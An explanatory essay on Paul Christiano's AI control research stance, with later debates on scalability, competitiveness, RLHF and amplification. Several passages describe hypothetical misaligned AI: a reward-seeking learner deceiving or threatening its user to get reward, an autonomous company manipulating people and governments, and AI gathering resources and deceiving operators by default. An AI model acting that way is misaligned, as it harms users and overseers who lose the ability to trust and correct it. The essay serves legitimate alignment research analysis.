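# Paul Christiano's "A Possible Stance for AI Control Research" and the research agenda that followed

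## The post and its case for working on present-day AI

In a short blog post, *A possible stance for AI control research*, the computer scientist Paul Christiano proposed a way for people who worry about what advanced AI might do to choose research problems. He wrote that they should look for techniques they can apply to the AI systems of the day, and get those techniques to work. They should favour techniques that he called scalable, meaning that they will work at least as well when AI improves. As they solve easy versions of the problem, they should weaken their assumptions or make them more pessimistic, so that the problem gets harder and the solutions cover more cases.

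The post is one of about forty pieces in *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, which Christiano copied from Medium to Arbital around February 2016. A grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, supported the writing. In May 2015 he was a doctoral student in the theory of computing at Berkeley, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Paul Christiano, May 2, 2015* (2015). He finished the doctorate in 2017 and then did alignment research at OpenAI.

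Christiano used "AI control" in a broad sense. His companion post, *Scalable AI control*, defined it as the problem of getting AI systems to do what we want, to the best of their abilities. More exactly, he wanted to shrink a gap between how well AI can serve human values and how well it can serve other goals. Such a gap could open if engineers become very good at building systems that maximise a score, but human values turn out to be impossible to express as a score. The best systems would then pursue some simple stand-in for what people want. (The phrase "AI control" now usually refers to safeguards against AI that may be misaligned, and Christiano's older sense is mostly called "alignment".) *Handling destructive technology* (2016) still used the older sense. In that post, Christiano granted that solving AI control would only delay the need for global coordination, but he thought it was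 worth doing anyway.

An interview Christiano gave some years later to the podcast AXRP (2021) helps show why the gap would matter. He said that a misaligned AI is not so different from a bad employee, and that the problem is how many there would be. If machines do nearly all the important thinking, it is as if every person had ten bad employees, which would leave society in a very awkward position even if it could still thwart them for a while.

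### Near-term and long-term research

The post describes a spectrum of research, from work on the control problems that foreseeable techniques might pose in the near future to work on problems that unknown techniques might pose much later. Plenty of research fits both descriptions, but Christiano thought the choice of timescale changes what researchers should do first.

Working on present-day AI has several advantages. Researchers can run experiments and argue about particular designs, because the designs exist. Those designs may be a poor model of later AI, but Christiano saw no reason to think they were worse than any other specific guess. Work that engages with existing practice also connects researchers with the people who build AI. And a contribution made today matters much more if the problem becomes pressing soon, because if it stays remote for decades, a larger and better-informed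 community will surpass today's work.

Christiano also gave three considerations against focusing on present-day AI. First, advanced AI probably won't come soon or bear much relation to current methods, so it may be safer to study difficulties that almost any design would face. Second, theory may have to advance in a fixed order, with each result depending on the one before. Nobody could do much useful theory in this area without probability and logic, and something equally basic may be missing today. Third, few people work on foundations, while empirical AI research is crowded.

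Christiano responded to the concern about crowding by noting that hardly any of this empirical research aims at control. He estimated that someone interested in scalable approaches would find at most a handful of full-time equivalents working on the best problems. He saw the many researchers in neighboring areas as a benefit, since some might start working on control and all of them would be building the systems that any safeguard has to fit into.

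The difficulty of seeing ahead is harder to dismiss. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, called it "nearsightedness" in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. He argued that people see distant threats poorly, so specific research done now could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, when they know what they are facing. He concluded that the early years are mostly for building up people, money and a sense of direction. He allowed that research requiring a long sequence of steps might need an early start, though he was less sure of this factor than of any other in the essay.

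Because future AI is hard to foresee, Christiano proposed working on the AI that already exists. He acknowledged that this was a bet on advanced AI arriving soon and resembling existing systems, and that the bet would probably lose. But he argued that long-term research also relies on assumptions about what future AI will look like and how it will go wrong, and that these are at least as doubtful. He considered the two approaches roughly even in this respect, and preferred near-term work because existing systems can be understood in detail. Since both kinds of work have diminishing returns, he recommended doing some of each, with near-term work getting the larger share.

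### MIRI's case for foundations

The main long-term programme of the time came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) assumed that smarter-than-human AI was probably decades away and argued for starting on the theory immediately. They chose problems that they expected almost any sufficiently advanced system to raise, whether it came in ten years or a hundred, and that nobody could safely leave to an AI to solve.

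MIRI's best illustration is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe reasoned that no machine could play it, because the position on the board doesn't determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player as a procedure that searches the tree of possible moves and backs up from bad branches. The procedure is impractical because no computer can search the whole tree, but without the idea of the tree it would be hard to say why a chess program's shortcuts deserve any trust. MIRI wanted ideas of that kind for intelligence in general. For instance, it wanted to know how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself, or about mathematical claims that it lacks the time to prove or refute ("logical uncertainty").

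Christiano and MIRI agreed that a very capable AI could have almost any goals, that it would by default gather resources and deceive its operators, and that patching one failure after another wouldn't work. They disagreed about AI whose internal workings nobody understands. MIRI's researchers thought that training a neural network hides a confusion without resolving it. For example, training a network to predict mathematical results leaves researchers no closer to understanding how to reason under logical uncertainty, because whatever method the network learns is hidden in its weights. They hoped to find an idealised algorithm first, so that they could explain why an AI built on it behaves as it does.

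Christiano suspected that good reasoning is messy in its details, like biology, and that the most capable systems would keep learning their rules from data. So he wanted a way to direct whatever methods work toward human ends. Suppose an unaligned system is competent because gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of a network to improve its score) has tuned it to do well on some measure. He thought researchers should then try to build an aligned system that is competent for the same reason, or find out precisely what stops them, and he expected to learn something either way.

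He also made a more practical complaint in *Scalable AI control*. MIRI's programme relies heavily on one view of how advanced AI will work. Most of the researchers he knew who objected to the programme found that view implausible, and there were no good rules for settling the disagreement. Even spectacular success on MIRI's own problems would not reduce their doubts. Experiments on working systems at least give both sides results to examine.

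This seems right as a point about persuasion but weaker as a reason to think theory can wait. Some theory may have to come first even if sceptics are hard to convince of that.

### The argument about serial progress

That possibility is the strongest argument for long-term work, and Christiano addressed it directly. The case for near-term work is that if AI arrives late, many people will have worked on control by then, so one more researcher today adds little to the total. The reply is that extra people may not help if each step has to wait for the one before it. A large future community would then spend years waiting for earlier steps to be finished, and someone who completes one of those steps today would save time for all of them. The value of starting early would therefore grow with the size of that community.

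Christiano answered that even an extreme version of this reply only cancels the advantage of numbers. A community with forty years still has more time to get through the queue than one with ten, and it has better tools and information. All else equal, near-term work is therefore more valuable, though it remains open whether the difference is modest or immense.

As an invented example, suppose that AI arrives in 10 years in the near case, after a total of 500 researcher-years of work on control, and in 40 years in the far case, after 100,000. If each doubling of the total brings the same benefit, the value of one more researcher-year is inversely proportional to the total. If researchers can also work in parallel, a researcher-year now is worth 200 times as much in the near case (1/500) as in the far case (1/100,000).

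If the work is instead strictly serial, a year's head start is worth a year of the whole community's effort. That is an average of 2,500 researcher-years in the far case, compared with 50 in the near case. Each researcher-year is worth 1/100,000 in the far case, for a total of 1/40, and 1/500 in the near case, for a total of 1/10. The ratio of near to far value falls from 200 to 4, but stays above 1, as Christiano said it would.

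The argument depends on "all else equal," but the two cases need not be equally likely. If the near case has a 10% chance and the far case 90%, the value of work on each should be multiplied by its probability.

| Invented example | Near-case advantage if both cases are equally likely | Near-case advantage at 10% against 90% | Chance of the near case at which the two break even |
|---|---|---|---|
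| Work can run in parallel | 200 | about 22 | about 0.5% |
| Work is strictly serial | 4 | about 0.44 | 20% |

If research can be done in parallel, near-term work is the better choice on almost any view about when AI will arrive. If it must be done serially, the choice depends on how likely AI is to arrive early, and someone who puts that probability at 10% should favor work aimed at later AI by more than two to one. A strong belief in serial progress therefore weakens the case for near-term research more than Christiano suggests in his summary.

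Christiano could answer with his earlier point that long-term work also rests on doubtful assumptions. If near-term work were certain to apply to AI that came soon, while foundational work had only a one-in-three chance of applying to AI that came late, the serial ratio would rise from 0.44 to about 1.3. But this answer depends on a judgement about how well foundational theory will stay relevant, which he and MIRI already disagreed about. In any case, he didn't think the evidence supported a strong view of serial progress.

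### The objection from expert systems

Christiano had encountered a historical objection to his advice. Someone who followed it a few decades earlier would have worked on control for expert systems, programs that reason from hand-written rules, which were then a leading approach to AI. That work would be of little use today.

The example of expert systems pushed Christiano the other way. He thought research on controlling them sounded pretty good compared with an equal head start on foundations, and he suggested three places where he and his critics might disagree. The first was how likely it looked at the time that hand-written rules would scale far past human level. He considered 10% a pessimistic estimate, and thought even that was high enough to matter a great deal. The second was how much each kind of old research would help with present systems. He thought they would help about equally,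 since both would have rested on assumptions that fit modern AI badly. The third was how much a ten-year head start on foundations would be worth now. He thought it would be worth little, because a bit of extra work today could make up the difference, whereas ten years of work in the 1970s would have mattered enormously if AI had become dangerous in the 1980s.

The first of these rests on a sound principle, that one should judge a bet by the odds at the time. The third is weaker, because saying that people could easily catch up on ten years of foundational work only repeats the claim that such work isn't very serial. It won't persuade anyone who thinks the work is serial. Christiano seems to have felt this, since he said that he didn't know which of the three was the real disagreement and suspected that other factors were at work.

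### Prosaic AI

Later that year, Christiano returned to the weakest part of his case, the chance that present techniques would matter at all. On 19 November 2016 he published an argument that refers to the earlier post and is listed in his roundup *my recent posts* as "Prosaic AI control". He used "prosaic AI" to mean AI that can match human behaviour without any new insight into how intelligence works, built by extending known machine learning methods with more computing power and a good deal of adjustment.

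He put the chance of this above 10%. Over thirty years, learning algorithms with lots of data and computation had done surprisingly well compared with approaches that require someone to understand how to think. He guessed that someone forced in 1990 to write down a concrete way general AI might work could easily have given the same cluster of methods a 10–20% chance.

Christiano imagined using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, to run an autonomous company that maximises its profit. With powerful enough learning, the system might sell cheaper widgets than any human firm, but it might also manipulate people and influence governments. The shareholders would benefit only while they kept effective control of its hardware or its reward, and nobody knew how to train it to want what they wanted.

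Next he weighted the early scenario by importance. He guessed that an hour of alignment work matters perhaps ten times more if AI arrives within 15 years than if it arrives later, because of diminishing returns alone. That figure is between the 4 and the 200 in the invented example. It puts the break-even chance of early AI at about 9%, so someone can find the argument persuasive without thinking early AI is likely.

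*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor of Forethought, challenges this kind of weighting. MacAskill and Taylor multiply the risk that a person can remove by the value of the future this would save. They estimate that the future is worth 30–50% more if AI research becomes fully automated around 2035 than if it does so by the end of 2027. Later automation also leaves more time for money and expertise to grow. For donors, this favours the later date. For researchers who can start at once, whom Christiano was addressing, they still find it plausible that the earlier date wins. A discount of about a third would still leave most of a tenfold weight in place.

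He also argued that alignment researchers can gain only a limited amount by waiting until the details of advanced AI are known. Suppose the right approach depends entirely on one unknown detail, and the most likely possibility has a 40% chance. A researcher who assumes that possibility will be right 40% of the time, and in those cases does as well as if they had known. So knowing in advance could make the work at most 1/0.4, or 2.5, times as productive. In general, the limit is one divided by the probability of the most likely possibility.

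The bound is correct, but it is reassuring only if that probability is fairly high. It may well be high for the major choices of architecture, since there are few of them. The bound gives no reassurance if the real answer is something nobody has listed, but prosaic AI excludes that case by definition.

Some researchers at MIRI thought that aligning prosaic AI was probably infeasible. Christiano replied that this would be very hard to establish, since the claim has to cover every approach anyone might ever try. He added that if it were true, good evidence for it would be extremely valuable, because people would then know that they could not catch up on alignment afterwards and would have to rely on coordination to prevent a catastrophe.

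### The forecast ten years on

In the post, Christiano predicted that the control problem was "not likely to be relevant soon" and that it was unlikely to be relevant to systems using only the techniques that then looked most promising.

The first half has aged badly. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) starts from an estimate by METR, which measures what AI systems can do, that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. All the forecasters in the group now expect that, unless someone deliberately slows development, 2027 will probably bring AI so capable that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human researchers and no AI. Christiano's view has changed too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano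 sees a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

Ten years counted as "soon" by the standards of the field. Ord (2026) recalls in *Broad Timelines* that people used to call a forecast short if it put advanced AI 10 to 20 years away. Christiano gave the same range in November 2016, when he wrote that if prosaic AI was possible at all, there was a significant chance of roughly human-level AI within 10 to 20 years. Not everyone has since narrowed their estimates to the next year or two. In March 2026 Ord gave a median of 2038 for AI that transforms the world, with an 80% interval from 3 years to 100, but even on that estimate the problem is one for people working now.

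Correcting this mistake strengthens his argument. The best objection to near-term work was that early AI was improbable, and in the invented example only that improbability could favour the far case. If the chance of the near case rises from 10% to 50%, near-term work is ahead by 4 to 1 even if research is strictly serial. A programme that needed forty years of theory would also have run out of time.

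This does not prove that he was right, though. He had told his critics to judge work on expert systems by the odds at the time, and his own advice should be judged the same way, even though events turned out in its favor. In early 2016 he thought the near case unlikely, and his advice has to rest on the reasons he had then, which were the ratios and his doubts about long-term assumptions. The arrival of AI has barely affected those reasons.

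The half of the forecast about techniques has held up better, though the evidence still counts slightly against him. Ord points out that nine years before he wrote, there were no large language models or transformers, the network design they run on. In 2016 Christiano expected that prosaic superhuman AI would most likely come from reinforcement learning. Present systems first learn from enormous amounts of human text, and developers shape their behaviour in later stages of training. Forethought suggests that this may make them unusually safe, since they pick up a deep understanding of human values that a system trained from nothing to win strategy games would lack. A researcher working on present-day AI in 2016 was therefore studying the right general family of methods but missing the learning from human text, which may have changed the problem. Christiano had allowed for such changes by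 asking for techniques that would keep working as AI progressed, and whether any did is a separate question from when AI arrived.

Another of his guesses from that period looks worse. In *Scalable AI control* he wrote that doing nothing about control would probably turn out fine, because people would learn to build AI that does what they want by the time they could build AI that does much of anything. He worked on the problem in case he was wrong. That guess is hard to reconcile with his call for a pause.

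## What it takes for a technique to be scalable and competitive

In the stance post, Christiano asked for techniques that keep working as AI improves, but he didn't say how far AI would improve or in what way. He addressed this in *Scalable AI control*, where he wrote that AI can advance in many ways rather than along a single line of "capability", so a technique is scalable only with respect to a particular kind of progress. He started with the kinds that are easy to foresee, such as faster computers, better optimisation methods and richer classes of model. Once a technique can handle those, researchers can ask whether it would keep working after progress in methods that are still impractical, and eventually after developments that nobody predicted.

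For systems that learn from a score, the extreme version of the test is to imagine a system that always picks the highest-scoring output, and ask whether the control technique still works or was relying on the system's limitations. Christiano credited MIRI with this way of thinking. His version assumes that reinforcement learning will stay dominant, which he called plausible though unlikely, and that nobody will get better at designing rewards, which he called implausible. He made both assumptions deliberately, to find problems worth solving, much as someone designing safety features for a future car doesn't assume the car will already have them.

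Christiano's definition of control as a gap also needed clarifying, because some values may be harder to satisfy than others, whoever pursues them. An AI serving human values might therefore do worse than one serving a simpler goal, even if nobody had failed at control. So Christiano compared the two on intermediate aims that almost any goal requires, such as acquiring and protecting resources. If an AI gathers resources for people as effectively as an unaligned AI gathers them for itself, the gap that worried him is closed.

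Christiano would have been happy with a technique that made future systems 1% harder to deploy, or that took a constant amount of work to apply to each new problem. He objected to techniques that depend on insights nobody has had yet, or on an amount of work that is large compared with all of AI research.

### The party planner and the car

Suppose a user trains a reinforcement learner by asking it for things and pressing a reward button when satisfied. Christiano thought this would control the systems of the time well enough, but would get worse as they improved. Once the learner is better than the user at planning parties, for example, the user can't judge its plans well, and training favours plans that look good over plans that would make a good party. The learner is also trained to pursue reward, not the user's approval, so a capable one is liable to deceive or threaten the user to get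 the button pressed. If the learner's own income depended on parties, by contrast, it would put all its skill into throwing the most profitable one, and the gap is this difference in effectiveness.

His other example is a car that learns by copying people. Engineers record what an expert driver sees and does, and train a model to predict the driver's actions. The model may drive decently, but it will never drive much better than a human. A person who expects the car in front to brake still takes hundreds of milliseconds to react to the brake lights, and a model that copies the person copies the delay. A system that learns from the goals of driving (don't crash, ride smoothly, arrive quickly) can react without that delay.

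The copying car fails because it performs worse than cars whose makers didn't accept the same restriction, not because it deceives anyone. Christiano later made competitiveness a separate requirement, but his definition of the gap already covers it, since a safe technique that wastes much of the AI's ability also leaves a gap.

Because researchers can't test a technique directly on AI that doesn't exist yet, Christiano considered a substitute in which a weak AI agent plays the human. The agent has a goal that is hard to communicate, and researchers try to design a much more powerful assistant that will achieve it. Christiano thought this might be more promising than his own approach, but saw that it could give misleading results. For example, the agent could pass its reward signal to the assistant. That would solve the test problem but wouldn't help people, who have no such signal to pass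 on.

### A benchmark and its aligned counterpart

In slides from January 2017, also titled *Scalable AI control*, Christiano framed the gap as a comparison between a "benchmark AI", which developers build from some set of ingredients without regard to alignment, and an "aligned analog" of it. He wanted the analog to be aligned and nearly as efficient as the benchmark, and to remain so as the ingredients improve. Each possible AI design therefore poses its own alignment problem.

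Suppose the benchmark is the autonomous company from Christiano's argument about prosaic AI. To match it, researchers would have to use the same algorithm, data and computing power to produce a company that earns about as much while its owners stay in control. If they can do this for whatever AI turns out to work, nobody has a reason to build the dangerous version. Otherwise, developers have an incentive to "skimp" on alignment, and unaligned AI gains influence. Society then has a legal and political problem, whose difficulty depends on how close the researchers came to matching the benchmark.

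### Secure, competitive and scalable

Christiano gave the fullest account of his standards in *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* (6 February 2017). He asked for solutions that are secure, competitive and scalable, and thought most research programmes were very unlikely to deliver all three.

A secure technique works acceptably even when an adversary influences the AI's surroundings. Christiano hoped that an AI would never respond to a bad input by actively trying to hurt people, at least while people kept physical control of its hardware and training, though he did not expect it to perform well in the worst case. Showing this takes argument and analysis as well as experiments, because an adversary will look for cases the experimenters missed.

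Christiano's scalability requirement was now stricter too. It probably excludes any hand-written reward function, because a sophisticated enough learner will exploit whatever the function leaves out. He argued that anyone who expects faster computers to make alignment easy should at least be able to explain how the extra computing power would help, and that a precise enough explanation would itself be a scalable proposal.

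An AI built with a competitive technique has little overhead compared with the best AI developers could build by any means. Developers can use the technique without doing special engineering for each task, using much more data and computation, or avoiding particular methods. Christiano listed the stance post among his earlier writings on this requirement, although in it he argues for scalability and doesn't set a standard for overhead.

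He also gave a more exact criterion, that the cost of alignment should be "sublinear". If C is the total resources that go into an AI system and a(C) is the part that goes to alignment, including both research and running costs, then

a(C) / C → 0 as C grows.

Suppose a(C) = C^0.8. Then alignment takes 6.3% of the resources when C is a million units and 1% when C is ten billion. The amount spent on alignment still rises, from about 63,000 units to 100 million, but more slowly than the total. If alignment always takes 20%, the technique fails.

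| Invented cost of alignment | Share at C = 10^6 | Share at C = 10^10 | Sublinear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C^0.8 | 6.3% | 1% | yes |
| C / log₁₀ C | 16.7% | 10% | yes |
| 20% of C | 20% | 20% | no |
| 1% of C | 1% | 1% | no |

The constant 1% overhead in the last row fails the criterion, although Christiano had earlier said that a 1% increase in difficulty would seem great, and it is the smallest overhead in the table until C passes ten billion. The overhead in the second row is sublinear but doesn't fall to 1% until C reaches 10^100. The criterion describes the trend as C grows without limit, while developers choose between systems of a definite size. It is useful for theory, where a researcher can often show how overhead grows without knowing its exact amount, but it can't show that a technique's overhead will be small enough when it matters.

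### Why the cost matters

Christiano demands competitiveness partly because it guards against wishful thinking. Researchers can fairly easily see whether a technique could plausibly match unaligned AI, but predicting how far behind an uncompetitive one will fall is very hard. A proposal that forbids some training method, for instance, will clearly be at a disadvantage if that method turns out to be important, but nobody can say how large the disadvantage will be. Given that uncertainty, a researcher who accepts "some cost" can easily conclude that things will probably be OK.

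His other reason is that safety would require global coordination if reliable control made AI less efficient. The most efficient systems would then by default come from whoever accepted the largest risk of catastrophe. A government could require everyone within its borders to accept the loss of efficiency, though Christiano thought even that would be troublesome. But a country that held back its own industry would risk being overtaken by a less careful one. He expected society to accept some loss of efficiency for alignment in the end, and wanted researchers to make it as small as possible so that coordination would be easier.

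A change to Anthropic's safety policy bears on this argument. In the first version, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. It now separates the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever other companies do from a more ambitious list for the whole industry, which it will not promise to follow alone.

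The reasoning in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) closely resembles Christiano's. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Cost also mattered. When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had introduced its existing safeguards, aimed largely at chemical and biological weapons, on its own and at reasonable cost, but that the protections it had planned for more capable models might be impossible without collective action. It cited a report in which RAND judged that the strictest standard for protecting a model from theft was not currently possible and would probably need help from the national security community.

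This supports Christiano's view of what companies will do, but it is weaker evidence about alignment. Much of the burden comes from stopping thieves and malicious users, which an AI company would have to do even if its models were perfectly aligned. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet happened, so it was acting on the same prediction as Christiano, not on experience of being overtaken.

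On 30 November, Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks on its own. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the delay could be longer if progress on safety was unsatisfactory by January, as Johnson reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Johnson describes a delay in release, whereas ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes one in training. The difference matters because a late release mainly costs revenue, while late training also lets rivals catch up in capability. The company's shares jumped on the news, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026).

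Amodei believes that the benefits of caution can offset its burdens on a company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new employees who joined because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a safeguard can hurt a company's competitiveness less than its use of computing power suggests, because it also attracts staff and customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which pushes others to race too.

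The delay shows that Christiano overstated the point when he wrote that nobody can use uncompetitive techniques unilaterally, since a leading company can accept a modest disadvantage alone. But six weeks is a short delay, and Amodei still combined it with a call for legislation to limit the speed of development across the whole frontier. He still regards stopping AI development as infeasible. The evidence fits a weaker version of the argument, in which companies accept small disadvantages voluntarily but want everyone bound by the same rules before they accept large ones.

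### Will aligned AI always cost more?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who debated Christiano's proposals at length, doubted that researchers could meet the cost standard. Dai argued that an aligned AI needs something an unaligned one doesn't, such as a human controller or a process for working out what people value. This added complexity makes the system more expensive to design, maintain and defend against attack. Developers also have to preserve its alignment each time they revise it. Dai expected many messy problems of this kind rather than a single deep obstacle.

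This was also a problem for Christiano's fallback, which was that a proof of impossibility would at least persuade people to coordinate. Dai thought that some possible AI design is almost certainly both efficient and aligned, so nobody was likely to find a fundamental reason why people couldn't build one. A proof that one approach fails would cover only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, and the people who needed convincing would assume that another approach works.

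Christiano replied that he expected alignment to take extra work but hoped the amount would be sublinear. At one point he had asked for a constant amount, but he withdrew that as too strong. When another participant expected large trade-offs, he agreed that aligned systems would take more work and asked whether the difference would be 1,000% or 0.1%. He had seen no strong argument that the extra work must grow in proportion to the system, and guessed that it would not, though he found both views plausible. He also narrowed what he needed to prove. For each research programme that might produce powerful AI, he wanted a recipe that turns its hardware, models and training methods into a competitive aligned system. He suspected that such recipes exist for some programmes and not others. He thought that showing a particular programme has none would be enough to persuade people to treat it with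 care.

Dai pointed out that recipes for two programmes might not work on a system that combines both programmes. Christiano planned to handle combinations one at a time, starting with those developers seemed most likely to use, and admitted that this was unlikely to succeed without new concepts.

Dai lists costs but doesn't establish whether they grow in proportion to the total. Designing a controller may be a large one-time expense that becomes a smaller share as the total grows. Keeping a system aligned is more worrying because that cost recurs with every revision. Its share falls only if checking a new system gets cheaper relative to building one, and neither Dai nor Christiano had evidence about that.

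### When to give up on a strict standard

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah raised a different problem in a comment on *Directions and desiderata*. He thought the requirements were very difficult to meet and perhaps unnecessary for a good outcome. Christiano planned to aim for techniques that would certainly be enough, and to lower the standard only if he found a fundamental obstacle. Shah argued that even if the requirements are impossible to meet, this may be very hard to discover. Researchers could spend years trying to guarantee that an AI is secure without succeeding or learning why they can't. Meanwhile, the systems people train might be robust enough never to fail catastrophically, in which case most of the work would have been useless. Shah attributed his view to pessimism about how much conceptual thinking can achieve. He was less confident in it because he could think of a few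 cases where such thinking had been very important.

Christiano partly anticipated this in the post. He had not yet seen a fundamental obstacle, and until he did, he thought there was a significant chance that the goals were achievable, or nearly so. If there was one, understanding it in detail would also improve later research.

These are good reasons to begin, but they don't include a criterion for stopping. Shah worries that researchers might find neither a solution nor an obstacle, in which case they could keep truthfully saying that they had seen no obstacle. Christiano's strict standards need some limit on how long researchers pursue them before trying something weaker.

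The philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposed a weaker standard in 2025. By his definition, people solve the alignment problem if they build superintelligent AI agents, avoid losing control to them, and can safely use the agents' main beneficial abilities. He does not require techniques that keep working up to the most powerful AI possible. He expects people to get much of the help they need from the first safe superintelligent systems. If those systems can't find a safe way to go further, he doubts that humans working in advance would have done better.

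Carlsmith also rejects "fully competitive safety", which would let a careful developer keep up with even extremely reckless ones. He asks only for "adequately competitive safety", meaning that the overhead of safety (often called the "alignment tax") is low enough, given the actual competition, to prevent a loss of control. In the formula, a(C)/C only has to stay below the level that rivals' behaviour allows, rather than approach zero. Most developers have their own reasons to avoid losing control, so that level may be well above zero, and sharing information and safety techniques could raise it. Carlsmith still considers some overhead too high whatever rivals do. For example, if a safe AI ran a thousand times more slowly, people would lose many of the benefits they built it for.

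This avoids the endless search that worried Shah, because researchers can succeed without a guarantee that covers every future system. But it brings back the uncertainty that Christiano wanted to exclude. Nobody can tell whether a technique is competitive enough without knowing how rivals will behave. Carlsmith accepts that a developer might solve the problem in his sense and still be too late to prevent a disaster, because more reckless developers hold most of the power.

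Anthropic already faces this difficulty. It promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors can make a strong case that their own models are safe and Anthropic can't yet do the same. But it concedes that it often won't have enough information to know whether either condition holds, and will have to rely on its best judgement.

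## Human feedback and amplification as attempts to follow the advice

In *A possible stance for AI control research*, Christiano asked researchers to implement their techniques on existing AI systems. As an example of a technique that works now but may not later, he described having users judge an AI's behaviour after the fact. As AI improves, users may no longer understand what they are judging. His practical work at OpenAI addressed both points. He first helped make such feedback practical enough to train the reinforcement learners of 2017, then looked for a way to extend it to tasks that people can't judge unaided.

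### Learning from comparisons

Many tasks have no obvious score. It is hard to define a well-scrambled egg from a robot's sensor readings, though most people can recognize one. A person could give the rewards directly, but a reinforcement learner may need thousands of hours of experience, and nobody can watch all of it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a reward model, to predict what people would prefer, and let the agent learn from its predictions.

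The agent acts, and adjusts itself to collect as much predicted reward as it can. Meanwhile a person watches pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The reward model keeps adjusting to fit the choices people have made so far. If it assigns the two clips total rewards of R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

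If two clips have equal rewards, the probability that a person prefers either one is 50%. A lead of 1 raises the probability for the higher-reward clip to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better.

Simulated robots trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched those trained on the true score. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, and the results were more mixed. Contractors needed three to five seconds for each choice, so an experiment used between half an hour and five hours of human time. The method could also teach behaviour that had no score. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

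In Q*bert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model was trained only on early behaviour and sometimes captured only part of the goal. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and so kept the same rally going forever.

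OpenAI later replaced the clips with pairs of written answers, and by 2022 it was using the method, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train language models to follow instructions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that developers still rely on human or AI ratings for work that no program can check, such as creative writing. They usually collect the human ratings in advance, so the ratings fit the model less well as it changes, as happened with the Pong player.

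RLHF meets Christiano's test of practicality about as well as any alignment technique could. It fails his test of scalability because it depends on people recognising good work. Anyone can recognise a backflip in two seconds, but few people could compare two designs for a city's transit system that quickly, and waiting ten years to see how each one performs would make training very slow. On tasks that people can't judge well, a capable agent that maximises predicted approval would have an incentive to look good, as the party planner with the reward button does.

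### Amplification, step by step

As a remedy, Christiano proposed giving the judge assistants. In ALBA, the version he published in 2016, a person first trains a weak agent by rewarding it. Several copies of that agent, working together and with more time, then supply the rewards for a slightly stronger agent, and the process repeats. Christiano (2017) described this in his slides as "bootstrapping" a reward function. ALBA fell short of the working technique that his own advice called for. The code he wrote to make the scheme precise, *alba*, used mocked-up AI capabilities, and he acknowledged that the scheme had "deal-breaking problems".

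Ajeya Cotra's 2018 summary, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, compares Christiano's scheme to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo Zero has a network that predicts good moves. A search procedure uses the network many times as it looks ahead, and so finds better moves than the network would alone (amplification). The network is then trained to predict the result of the search directly (distillation), which makes the next search stronger. Go has rules that determine who won, but most important tasks don't, so Christiano's scheme has to rely instead on a person's judgement about how to divide up a question and combine the answers.

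Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, got a version of this running. It involves an expert H and a learner X, and four processes run in parallel:

1. H takes a question, asks X a few subquestions, and combines the replies into an answer.
2. A second network, H′, learns to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines replies, so that H has less to do.
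3. H′ answers many more questions with the help of X.
4. X learns to produce those answers directly, without the intermediate steps.

At first X replies at random, so H can answer only the questions that need no help. X learns to copy those answers. With X's help, H can then answer slightly harder questions, and X learns to copy those answers too.

For example, one task gives X a rule for shuffling 64 items and asks where an item ends up after k shuffles. To find its position after 13 shuffles, H asks X where it is after 6, asks X where an item starting from there would be after 6 more, and looks up the last shuffle. H can work out two or three shuffles from lookups alone. Once X has learned those, H can use X's answers to work out 4 to 7 shuffles, then 8 to 15 once X has learned those too, and eventually up to 63.

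| Task | How H divides a question | Questions H had to divide |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated shuffling | Halve the number of shuffles | 7,000 |
| Evaluating a chain of definitions | Evaluate the two variables in the definition | 6,000 |
| Finding the label of a group of linked points | Move to a point nearer the label and ask again | 20,000 |
| Shortest path through a network | Take one step, ask for the remaining distance, add one | 24,000 |
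| Adding up all values that match a pattern | Fill in one blank both ways and add the results | 10,000 |

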